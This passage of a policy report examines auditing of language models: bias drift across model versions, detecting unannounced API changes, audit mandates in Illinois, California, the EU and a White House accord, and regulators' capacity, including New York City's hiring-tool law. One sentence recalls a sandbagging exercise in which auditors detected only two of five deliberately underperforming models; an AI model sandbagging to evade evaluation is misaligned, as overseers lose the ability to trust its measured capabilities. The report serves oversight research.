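Customers cannot count on much warning before a provider withdraws a model. The public policies that Facchini read promised between zero and six months' notice for generally available models. In both cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, the provider had promised six months and gave about three. One of these was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI plans to shut down in January 2027. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not say whether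 either applied.

### Can a bias outlast the evidence for it?

Facchini's explanation, a theory of "evidence anchoring", depends on two factors. The first is whether the bias belongs to one model or many models share it, perhaps because developers train them on similar text. The second is whether the provider or the organisation that answers for the model's use decides when the model changes. If many models share the bias and the provider controls the changes, the bias can persist while the audit result goes out of date.

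Within this task, there is strong evidence that the premium for elite founders persists. Elite founders did better in all 16 runs with the original pitch. In October, Facchini tested each of six models on six pitches, including a physiotherapy app and a market for second-hand children's clothes. The premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

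But Facchini chose elite education as a test case because every model showed a large bias there. Other biases may be less durable. In a single model, the French advantage disappeared within a year, and Gao and colleagues found that the racial gap in hiring decisions vanished or reversed between GPT-3.5 and later models. It is therefore safer to conclude that some biases persist than to state a general rule about classes of models. Facchini's study also covers only one of the four combinations of answers to the theory's two questions.

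The evidence for expiry has a different weakness. Facchini retested each model only once at the five-week interval, so nobody knows how much two runs normally differ. GPT-4.1's premium barely moved in those five weeks, from 0.37 to 0.38, which makes its change over the year more convincing. But Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 while the model's name stayed the same, and GPT-5.6 Sol's moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run, so some of what looks like drift may be ordinary instability. Facchini also developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data, so those rounds can illustrate it but not test it independently.

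Whether an audit result is still true also depends on what the auditor concluded. "GPT-4.1 favours founders from elite universities" was true on all three dates. "The premium is €16,950" was out of date a year later, and "French founders receive more than white Americans" was no longer true. A broad conclusion lasts longer but is less useful to someone who has to compare the bias with a legal limit.

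### How often models change

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) offer a partial check on these findings. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each a model as served by one provider. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words and compared the averages from one day to the next.

Researchers found 37 suspected changes that nobody had announced, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, about 58% of endpoints would change at least once during a yearly audit cycle (1 − e^(−0.86) ≈ 0.58). But the rate varied from 2.2 a year at the hosting company Fireworks to none on 19 OpenAI endpoints.

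The OpenAI result is evidence against the idea that GPT-4.1 was drifting, but it does not refute it. The monitoring overlapped with only the first few months of Facchini's year, and the researchers had set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. They also could not confirm most of the changes. Of the four companies they asked, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

### Keeping a conclusion current

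Regulators, auditors and customers could respond to drift in several ways, which put the work on different people.

| Remedy | Whom it binds | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | The deployer, who has to commission it | A full audit every year, even if nothing has changed | Changes between audits |
| New audit after a change | The deployer, who has to retest, and the provider, who has to announce changes | Depends on how often the provider changes the model | Changes that nobody announces |
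| Version identifier on every response | The provider, who has to supply it, and the deployer, who has to keep it | Probably little, apart from storage | Changes that leave the identifier the same |
| Continuous monitoring | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | As little as a dollar a year for a simple alarm | What changed, and whether it matters |
| Stated expiry conditions | The auditor, who writes them, and whoever relies on the report | Someone has to watch for the conditions | Changes that the auditor did not foresee |

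Yearly audits are easy to plan and enforce, and New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. But a yearly schedule isn't tied to when the model changes. Facchini would rather trigger new audits after events such as a retirement notice or a redirect.

Full audits after every change would be very expensive at Brundage and colleagues' prices. It makes more sense to rerun the original test first and commission a full audit only if the result has changed. A rerun can be quick, since one of Facchini's runs of 5,400 calls took just over an hour. But the auditor has to keep the exact prompts and scoring rules to tell whether a different result comes from a change in the model or in the test.

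Even an honest provider may fail to announce a change because it hasn't noticed it. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected the faults. At the worst point, they affected 16% of requests to one model.

A version identifier on every response would have shown which model answered Facchini in 2025, and it would reveal a redirect immediately. It is less useful for detecting version drift. Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same identifier in September and October 2026, although its elite premium grew. Facchini therefore proposes that providers add a fingerprint, a code that changes whenever the set-up behind the model changes.

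Outsiders can monitor a model without the provider's help. Tracking the probabilities of possible next words every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned those probabilities. The 2026 method needs only the model's words. It uses prompts for which two next words are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model makes one of them stop appearing. The researchers found such prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a redirect Together AI had announced. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year, though the models were mostly cheap ones.

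This kind of alarm cannot show whether a hiring tool has become less fair. A harmless hardware change might set it off, and a dishonest provider could recognise the monitoring prompts and keep answering them with the old model. Its proper use is as a signal for the deployer to rerun the fairness test.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state in the report which changes would make the conclusion lapse or drop to a lower level. The auditor would also name the model version, the safety settings and the way the company offers the system. The timing of checks would depend on what is being examined. An auditor might review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitor the public service's behaviour continuously. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts have not agreed on how large a change must be to count.

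For a single product, the auditor can specify in advance what would make the conclusion lapse. The report on the hiring tool might say that its conclusion no longer holds if the vendor rewrites its instructions to the model, the provider changes the model version, or a monthly rerun gives an impact ratio below 0.85. If the legal threshold is 0.8, that margin would give the vendor time to act.

Deployers can also avoid the provider's schedule by running an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on their own computers. They then decide when the model changes, but must pay for hardware and staff. Renting the same model from a hosting company does not give them that control, and 34 of the 37 suspected changes in the 2025 monitoring affected open-weight models. Most deployers rent, and none of the public contracts that Facchini read guarantees a stable model or a fixed notice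 period before a particular model changes.

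## Which laws and agreements require audits, and what do they demand?

Most of the audits described so far took place because a company agreed to them. By early December 2026, lawmakers had begun to require audits, but few of the new requirements applied yet. Under some rules, auditors check whether a company follows a safety framework it wrote itself, while under others they check whether its system or service meets requirements written by someone else.

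The table compares an Illinois law, three sets of European rules and a voluntary agreement with the White House. "High-risk" systems are those the European Union lists as such, including tools that screen job applicants.

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU Code of Practice | EU Digital Services Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | Companies that put such systems on the market | Companies that signed and have the most capable models | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic |
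| **Checked against** | The law's duties, mainly the company's own framework | The Act's requirements | Risk limits the company sets under the code | The Act's duties and any codes the company joined | Internal standards, due in January 2027 |
| **Who checks** | A third party | Usually the company itself | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | An independent audit organisation | An external auditor |
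| **Access** | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Documents and data, and the model as a last resort, where an outside body checks | Adequate access to the model | Data, premises and answers to questions | No legal right |
| **Published** | A summary and a redacted report | An entry in an EU database for most listed uses | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | A redacted report | Nothing among the dated commitments |
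| **Largest penalty** | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | The same, but only for breaching the AI Act | 6% of worldwide turnover | None |
| **Start** | January 2028 | December 2027 for hiring tools | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 2023 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

### Illinois: a yearly audit of the company's own framework

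Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed transparency and reporting duties on large developers, but Illinois is the first state to make them hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The California Legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a similar yearly audit, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

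The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines by the same thresholds of deaths, injuries and damage as California's SB 53. The framework must cover ten topics, such as the developer's thresholds for dangerous abilities, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from models the developer uses internally.

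Each year, the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the section of the Act that contains these duties. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports could appear well into 2028.

Under the Illinois statute, the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have experience working with frontier safety experts. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the statute describes a profession that does not yet exist. Accountants have standards for gathering evidence, but there is no agreed standard for how thoroughly to test whether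 a model can help with a biological weapon.

The auditor's right of access covers unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read material on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not explicitly mention interviews or running the model, so an auditor who wanted to interview people or run the model would have to argue that this falls within the "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit.

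The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also explain the audit's method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, so readers will learn something about the evidence behind a favourable conclusion. Many of the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored did not provide this information.

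Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If they ask to see more, the Act still gives them access only "with redactions". This is a weakness in the Illinois law, because the officials who enforce it may be unable to tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a serious failure. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general see the full report on request.

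The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to have an audit or violates its own framework. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

The audit covers less than the Act does. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, although the framework must explain how the company responds to incidents. The framework does not cover harms below the catastrophic threshold, so the employer in the hiring example would not learn from the report whether a model discriminates.

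The audited section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could reasonably go beyond reviewing documents and test whether the company's published claims are true. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore comply even if its risk assessment later turned out to be wrong.

### California and Virginia: rules for auditors

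California passed two laws in September 2026 that concern auditors and do not require any company to undergo an audit.

SB 813 creates an official status for auditors, the "independent verification organization" (IVO). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply and what expertise and independence they need. It must also explain how it would suspend an IVO, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading report. An applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Once designated, it reports on those methods to the agency and the legislature every year, but the law does not require anyone to publish the results of individual audits.

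The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says that no developer or deployer has to use an IVO. A company might still choose to use one because, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court can consider a good audit without having to accept it as a defence. This seems fair, since an audit is evidence of how careful the company was but cannot prove that it was careful enough.

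*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published by Fathom, which sponsored the bill, describes a more ambitious model. The government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes, licensed organisations would check systems against them, and companies would volunteer in return for a trusted signal and legal clarity. An earlier version of SB 813 was closer to this model. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have created a state commission to write minimum standards based on California law, and advanced safety standards that went substantially further. The final law has no such commission. It directs the agency to convene working groups on standards, but most of the agency's specific duties concern who may be an IVO. Approval could therefore mean different things depending on which IVO a company hired.

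The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the law more broadly, as a ban on any unregistered AI audit. A check on whether a developer follows the framework it must publish under California's SB 53 would probably count as a covered audit. An academic who sends matched applications to a hiring tool from outside probably would not need to register.

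Registered auditors must tell the auditee what they did not assess and where they lacked evidence or access. They cannot audit their own work and must keep their evidence for at least ten years. The law does not require anyone to publish the report. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration, and the agency can refer them to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can meet most of the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards.

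To register, auditors supply a description of their services, their certifications and their operating procedure. Registration does not prove competence, and the agency publishes a statement that it does not endorse the auditors. The register opens a year after Illinois's audits begin.

Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797 would originally have created a licence for verification organisations, according to VPAP (2026), a nonprofit that tracks Virginia politics. The version that passed, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), instead directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for such organisations is feasible. The commission has to consider the risks, the available measures of risk, other states' practices and the cost. It examines licensing only if it recommends a framework. Its report was due by 1 November 2026. The Transparency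 Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the law works as intended, but the Act does not oblige the commission to support one.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company sells a high-risk system or puts it into service. The assessment checks whether the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. It resembles an audit, but for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the company does the assessment itself, without an outside assessor.

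The vendor in the hiring example would check its own quality management, compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirm that its design process and monitoring match the documents. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database. No outside auditor has to approve the tool, so this report counts the process as a first-party audit.

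Some systems must be assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority. This applies to certain biometric systems when the company has not fully applied official technical standards, and to some AI in products that already need outside approval. The notified body can examine the training and test data. It can also request access to the model and its parameters if it has exhausted other reasonable ways to check conformity. Its certificates last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system, and it periodically audits the company's quality management. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

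The EU agreed in 2026 to postpone its rules for high-risk AI, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules for hiring tools and other listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027.

The postponement did not affect the duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, test them against attacks, and reduce the risks, but the Act does not require an outside evaluator. The Act presumes that this category includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Illinois's threshold.

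The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties, adds external testing. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks. They can skip this test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after a genuine search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. They also agree that, after release, they will give some outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards.

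The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations more than audits, because the company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company sends its full risk report to the European Commission's AI Office and publishes a summary only if that helps to assess or reduce the risk. A company can also refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

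The Digital Services Act contains the EU's most complete audit requirement. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year once the European Commission has designated them. The auditor checks whether the service has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing risks to children, elections and fundamental rights. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants use, and has a right to access data and premises and to get answers from staff.

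The auditor's conclusion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the auditor makes recommendations, and the company has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will act on them or why it disagrees. The company must publish the audit report and its own report within three months of receiving the audit, though it can remove confidential information.

This law covers language models only when they are part of a designated service. An auditor of X should therefore examine how the company assessed the risks from Grok on its social network, but a company that only sells access to a model through an API has no audit duty under this law. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the law's size threshold, but the audit duty also requires formal designation.

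### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. They committed to internal controls, internal audits, external audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

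The September text had no dates. The White House published several after a meeting with the administration's AI task force in December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

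The audits have no completion deadline. A company could hire an auditor in December, receive no report for two years, and still have met every deadline. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because a company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to be in place. That could be useful if the auditor helps spot gaps in the draft, but an auditor who helps write the standards will find it harder to criticise them later.

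The accord may still matter because it starts a year before Illinois's audits and includes companies that have disagreed about regulation. Meta, for example, signed it after refusing to sign the European code. But a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty, only embarrassment and perhaps political pressure.

### A draft bill in Congress

As of early December 2026, no U.S. federal law required audits of frontier developers. In June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) was a discussion draft that nobody had formally introduced. It included independent verification in the same part as transparency duties and whistleblower protections.

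Illinois's agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's rules, but only if the federal measure requires incident reports and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The White House accord is very unlikely to qualify in its present form, because it is voluntary and its commitments with set dates do not include incident reporting.

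### What each kind of audit can miss

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The verification is independent, but the company still writes much of the standard it is audited against.

Suppose two companies test how often their models give correct instructions for a dangerous laboratory task, and both models score 35%. One company's framework forbids release above 20%, and the other's forbids it above 50%. If the first company withholds its model and the second releases its own, an auditor could truthfully report that both complied.

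The first company could also raise its limit to 40% and release the model. Illinois would require it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but sets no standard for judging the justification. The penalty for breaking a framework may also encourage companies to write vague ones, with promises to "take appropriate steps" that are hard for an auditor to check, rather than specific promises such as stopping at 20%.

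Framework audits are better at finding neglect. For example, an auditor who compared Anthropic's promises with its system records might have found the eleven-month gap in its filter sooner. Framework audits also suit risks for which nobody yet knows the right threshold, because companies can try different approaches while outsiders check that they do what they say.

An outside standard would hold both developers to the same limit. But someone has to choose and defend that limit, and the standard may not cover dangers its writers did not foresee. It may also go out of date before officials can revise it, as the EU's late technical standards suggest. Companies can tune a model to a test they know in advance.

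An outside standard may not set a specific limit. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and lets the company judge which remaining risks are acceptable. The hiring vendor must therefore make many of the same choices as a frontier developer writing its own framework. The vendor also assesses itself, while the developer in Illinois must be audited by an outsider. A rule written by a legislature can therefore lead to less independent scrutiny than a framework written by the company.

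The Digital Services Act requires outside auditors to check compliance with legal duties, but it describes those duties in broad terms, such as "reasonable" and "effective" measures against risk. Auditors have to turn these terms into testable criteria, and two audit firms may do so differently.

Lawmakers could combine the approaches by setting a few firm limits for the worst dangers and letting companies write frameworks for the rest. Until they do, readers of an Illinois audit should compare the developer's framework with those of its rivals. The law makes all of them public, so readers can see whether a company promised to stop at 20% or at 50%.

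## Do regulators have the means to audit language models?

Each new audit mandate creates work for a public body. Officials have to notice when a company skips its audit, tell a careful report from a careless one, and respond to a bad result. Sometimes they also have to inspect a system themselves, for example when applicants complain about a hiring tool that an auditor approved. A regulator in that position needs:

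- legal power to demand the employer's records, the vendor's instructions to the model, and access to the model itself
- technical staff who can design a fair test and recognise a bad one
- computing power and software to run the test and analyse the results
- knowledge of how recruiters work, so that the test matches the way the employer uses the tool
- money to pay for all this
- the ability to act on a finding, by ordering changes, imposing a fine or going to court

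A regulator that lacks one of these may get little use from the others. For example, it could have the legal power to demand a million log entries but no staff who know how to analyse them. If it has skilled engineers but no legal power, they can examine only what the company agrees to show them.

### Six ways to inspect a platform

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) surveyed six methods that academics, journalists and campaigners had used to audit online platforms. It was written mainly for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, which was about to gain powers over online safety. The methods have different requirements, and some suit language models better than others.

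| Method | What the regulator needs | Use with language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Code audit:** inspectors read the source code | Power to obtain the code, and engineers who can find their way around it | Limited, because most behaviour comes from the weights. The code can still show how the company filters requests and what it rewarded in training |
| **User survey:** inspectors question users | Survey researchers and a way to reach users | Good for learning how far people rely on a model's answers, poor for establishing causes |
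| **Scraping audit:** a program collects what a website displays | A separate program for each site, which may break when the layout changes | Poor, because most conversations are private |
| **API audit:** a program exchanges data with the platform through an official interface | Access to the interface, which the regulator may have to compel | Very good, if the interface gives the same answers as the product |
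| **Sock-puppet audit:** programs pose as users | Convincing fake accounts and permission to use them | Good for products that adapt to a user's age or past conversations |
| **Crowd-sourced audit:** real users record what they see | Volunteers, recording software and privacy safeguards | Good for finding failures in real use, poor for estimating how common they are |

None of the six involves a model's weights or internal activations, so a regulator of language models needs skills that the survey did not cover. Those skills are scarce, and having them does not guarantee an answer. In the sandbagging game described earlier, the UK AI Security Institute's auditors could train the models but classified only two of five correctly.

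The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that technical tests are not enough for an inspection, and that regulators also need a company's written policies and interviews with staff about how they apply them. It wanted legislation to authorise the six methods explicitly, including for continuous monitoring, because an inspector who creates fake accounts could otherwise end up in a dispute with the company over its terms of use. It also wanted the legislation to let regulators penalise platforms that obstruct independent auditors.

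Audits vary widely in how much computing power they need. One of Facchini's runs of 5,400 queries took about an hour, which almost any agency could manage. But the outside inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face required roughly $400,000 worth of model use, which OpenAI supplied free. A regulator without a budget for such work would have to ask the company it was investigating to provide it.

### The European Union

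The European Commission's AI Office has unusually direct powers over the developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the office still prefers "technical compliance dialogues" and may use these powers when talks are not enough. That approach suits a small staff, but outsiders cannot easily tell what a company has conceded in private.

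Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, asked about the technical capacity of the European Commission's AI Office, said that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). This was before the office's AI Act enforcement powers took effect. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which wants firm enforcement, said about 35 people worked on enforcement (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The two figures describe different tasks, and the groups may overlap. Touzet wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

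The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission was expanding its staff as enforcement began.

National market-surveillance authorities, not the AI Office, will check most high-risk systems, such as the vendor's hiring tool. The AI Act entitles them to documentation and training data, and to source code if other checks prove insufficient. It also requires each government to give its authorities enough money and enough staff who understand AI, data protection and fundamental rights. Several governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming these authorities. The rules for hiring tools have been postponed to December 2027, which gives authorities more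 time to recruit, but a country that has barely started could still be unprepared.

### Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute started with more money than the EU AI Office but has much less power. Its initial funding was £100 million (about $135 million), compared with €46.5 million (about $55 million) for the AI Office, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The British government also freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy, and at least two people left the AI Office to join it in 2025. But the institute tests models by agreement with developers and, because it is not a regulator, cannot order a company to change one.

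The UK leaves enforcement to regulators that each cover one sector or one area of law. In 2024 the government offered them a shared £10 million to improve their AI skills, a tenth of the institute's starting budget. Some can already do useful work. That year the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, published audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates by protected characteristics, and that others guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations. Officials who understood recruitment and data protection could discover such problems without examining a model's weights. However, the companies had agreed to take part.

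The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also tests models by agreement with developers. Congress allotted its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million in 2024.

State attorneys general, by contrast, can demand documents and sue, and Illinois's attorney general will enforce the state's audit law. But their offices handle many kinds of cases, from fraud to antitrust, and usually hire technical experts for individual cases. States often share the cost of a large lawsuit. This helps once they have decided to sue, but it doesn't give any of them a team that tests models all year.

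The companies work with much larger sums. OpenAI's chief executive said that training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million, nearly twice the AI Office's initial funding. Illinois's law covers only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, about nine times that funding. Checking a model costs far less than training one, so a regulator doesn't need to match a developer's budget, but it does have to compete with developers for some of the same people.

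### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the best available test of what happens when an ordinary agency must enforce an audit mandate. The law covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions about hiring or promotion. It would cover the language model in the hiring example if the employer relied on the scores heavily enough. An independent auditor must examine the tool within a year before the employer uses it, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

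The audit is narrow. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor reports the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, along with impact ratios that compare each rate with the highest. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

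An impact ratio calculated at the median score can be a poor guide to whom the employer interviews. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median of 60, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only applicants who score above 90, and 10% of men and 5% of women score that high, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.5.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may exclude some periods from the historical data, as long as the report discloses this.

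### How many employers published an audit?

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. They might not use such a tool, might have emailed their notices or put their reports somewhere hard to find, or might have decided that the law doesn't apply to them. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore rent the same tool, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other criterion would need an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer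 gives the score. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Employers also have a reason not to look for bias, because publishing a bad impact ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case much more expensive than the penalty. The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, though the law doesn't specify whether each tool, applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation.

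Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and had found 44 reports containing 116 audits by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no central collection, so the search took hundreds of hours. Some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

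Many of the audits were weak. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was missing, which can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90, while another 300 applicants did not state their sex. If all 300 were women, the women's selection rate would lie between

450/(1,000 + 300) ≈ 0.35 and (450 + 300)/(1,000 + 300) ≈ 0.58,

depending on how many of the 300 the tool had selected. The impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.15. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The assumption that every missing applicant belongs to one group is extreme, as they acknowledge. When they assumed that missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

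The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few real records. At least one auditor apparently produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, which provides no information about the tool. More than half the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if each group's rate is divided by the highest rate.

The results look better or worse depending on whether one counts ratios or audits. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These findings are compatible, because an audit with 20 ratios may have only one below 0.8. Employers who expected bad results may have published nothing, so neither figure describes hiring tools in general.

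### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In findings published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find violations. It received only two complaints about automated hiring tools during the period, according to Hoodline (2026). That low number is weak evidence that employers were complying, because 75% of the calls that the Comptroller's auditors made to the city's 311 hotline about such tools never reached the department.

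The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations. It agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with companies and demonstrations of their tools.

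Vilda Vera Mayuga, the department's head at the time, told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The city's technology office had advised the department on writing the rules.

### Weak capacity or a weak law?

The review of 32 companies is the clearest evidence of weak capacity. The department needed staff who could recognise an incomplete audit and a procedure that required them to check for one. It did not need more legal power or access to a model, because the documents were already public. More money would have helped, but the department also failed to use expertise that another city office could have provided.

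The law also has drafting flaws that better staff would not fix. It sets no limit on disparities, so an employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish the result and keep using the tool, unless another law forbids this. It places the duties on employers, but the vendor often holds the data the auditor needs. The city could cheaply solve one problem by requiring employers to file their audits in a central public archive, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend.

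The law's vague scope is also partly a problem of capacity. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. But according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department's commissioner has subpoena authority. Both may be right if that authority comes from the department's general powers. The department could then ask employers how much weight they give a score, which researchers cannot do.

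The department has grown since the Comptroller's audit. Levine, Mayuga's successor, reported a budget of about $78.5 million, 409 staff and authority to employ 561 in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026). The city plans to add 181 positions by fiscal year 2029 for $17.9 million, or about $99,000 each, which is far less than leading AI companies pay specialists. The department also licenses more than 45,000 businesses and enforces many laws besides Local Law 144, which Levine's testimony did not mention. WilmerHale expects more sophisticated investigations, partly because the department has a new research and analytics division and an interest in algorithmic decisions.

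### Relying on the courts

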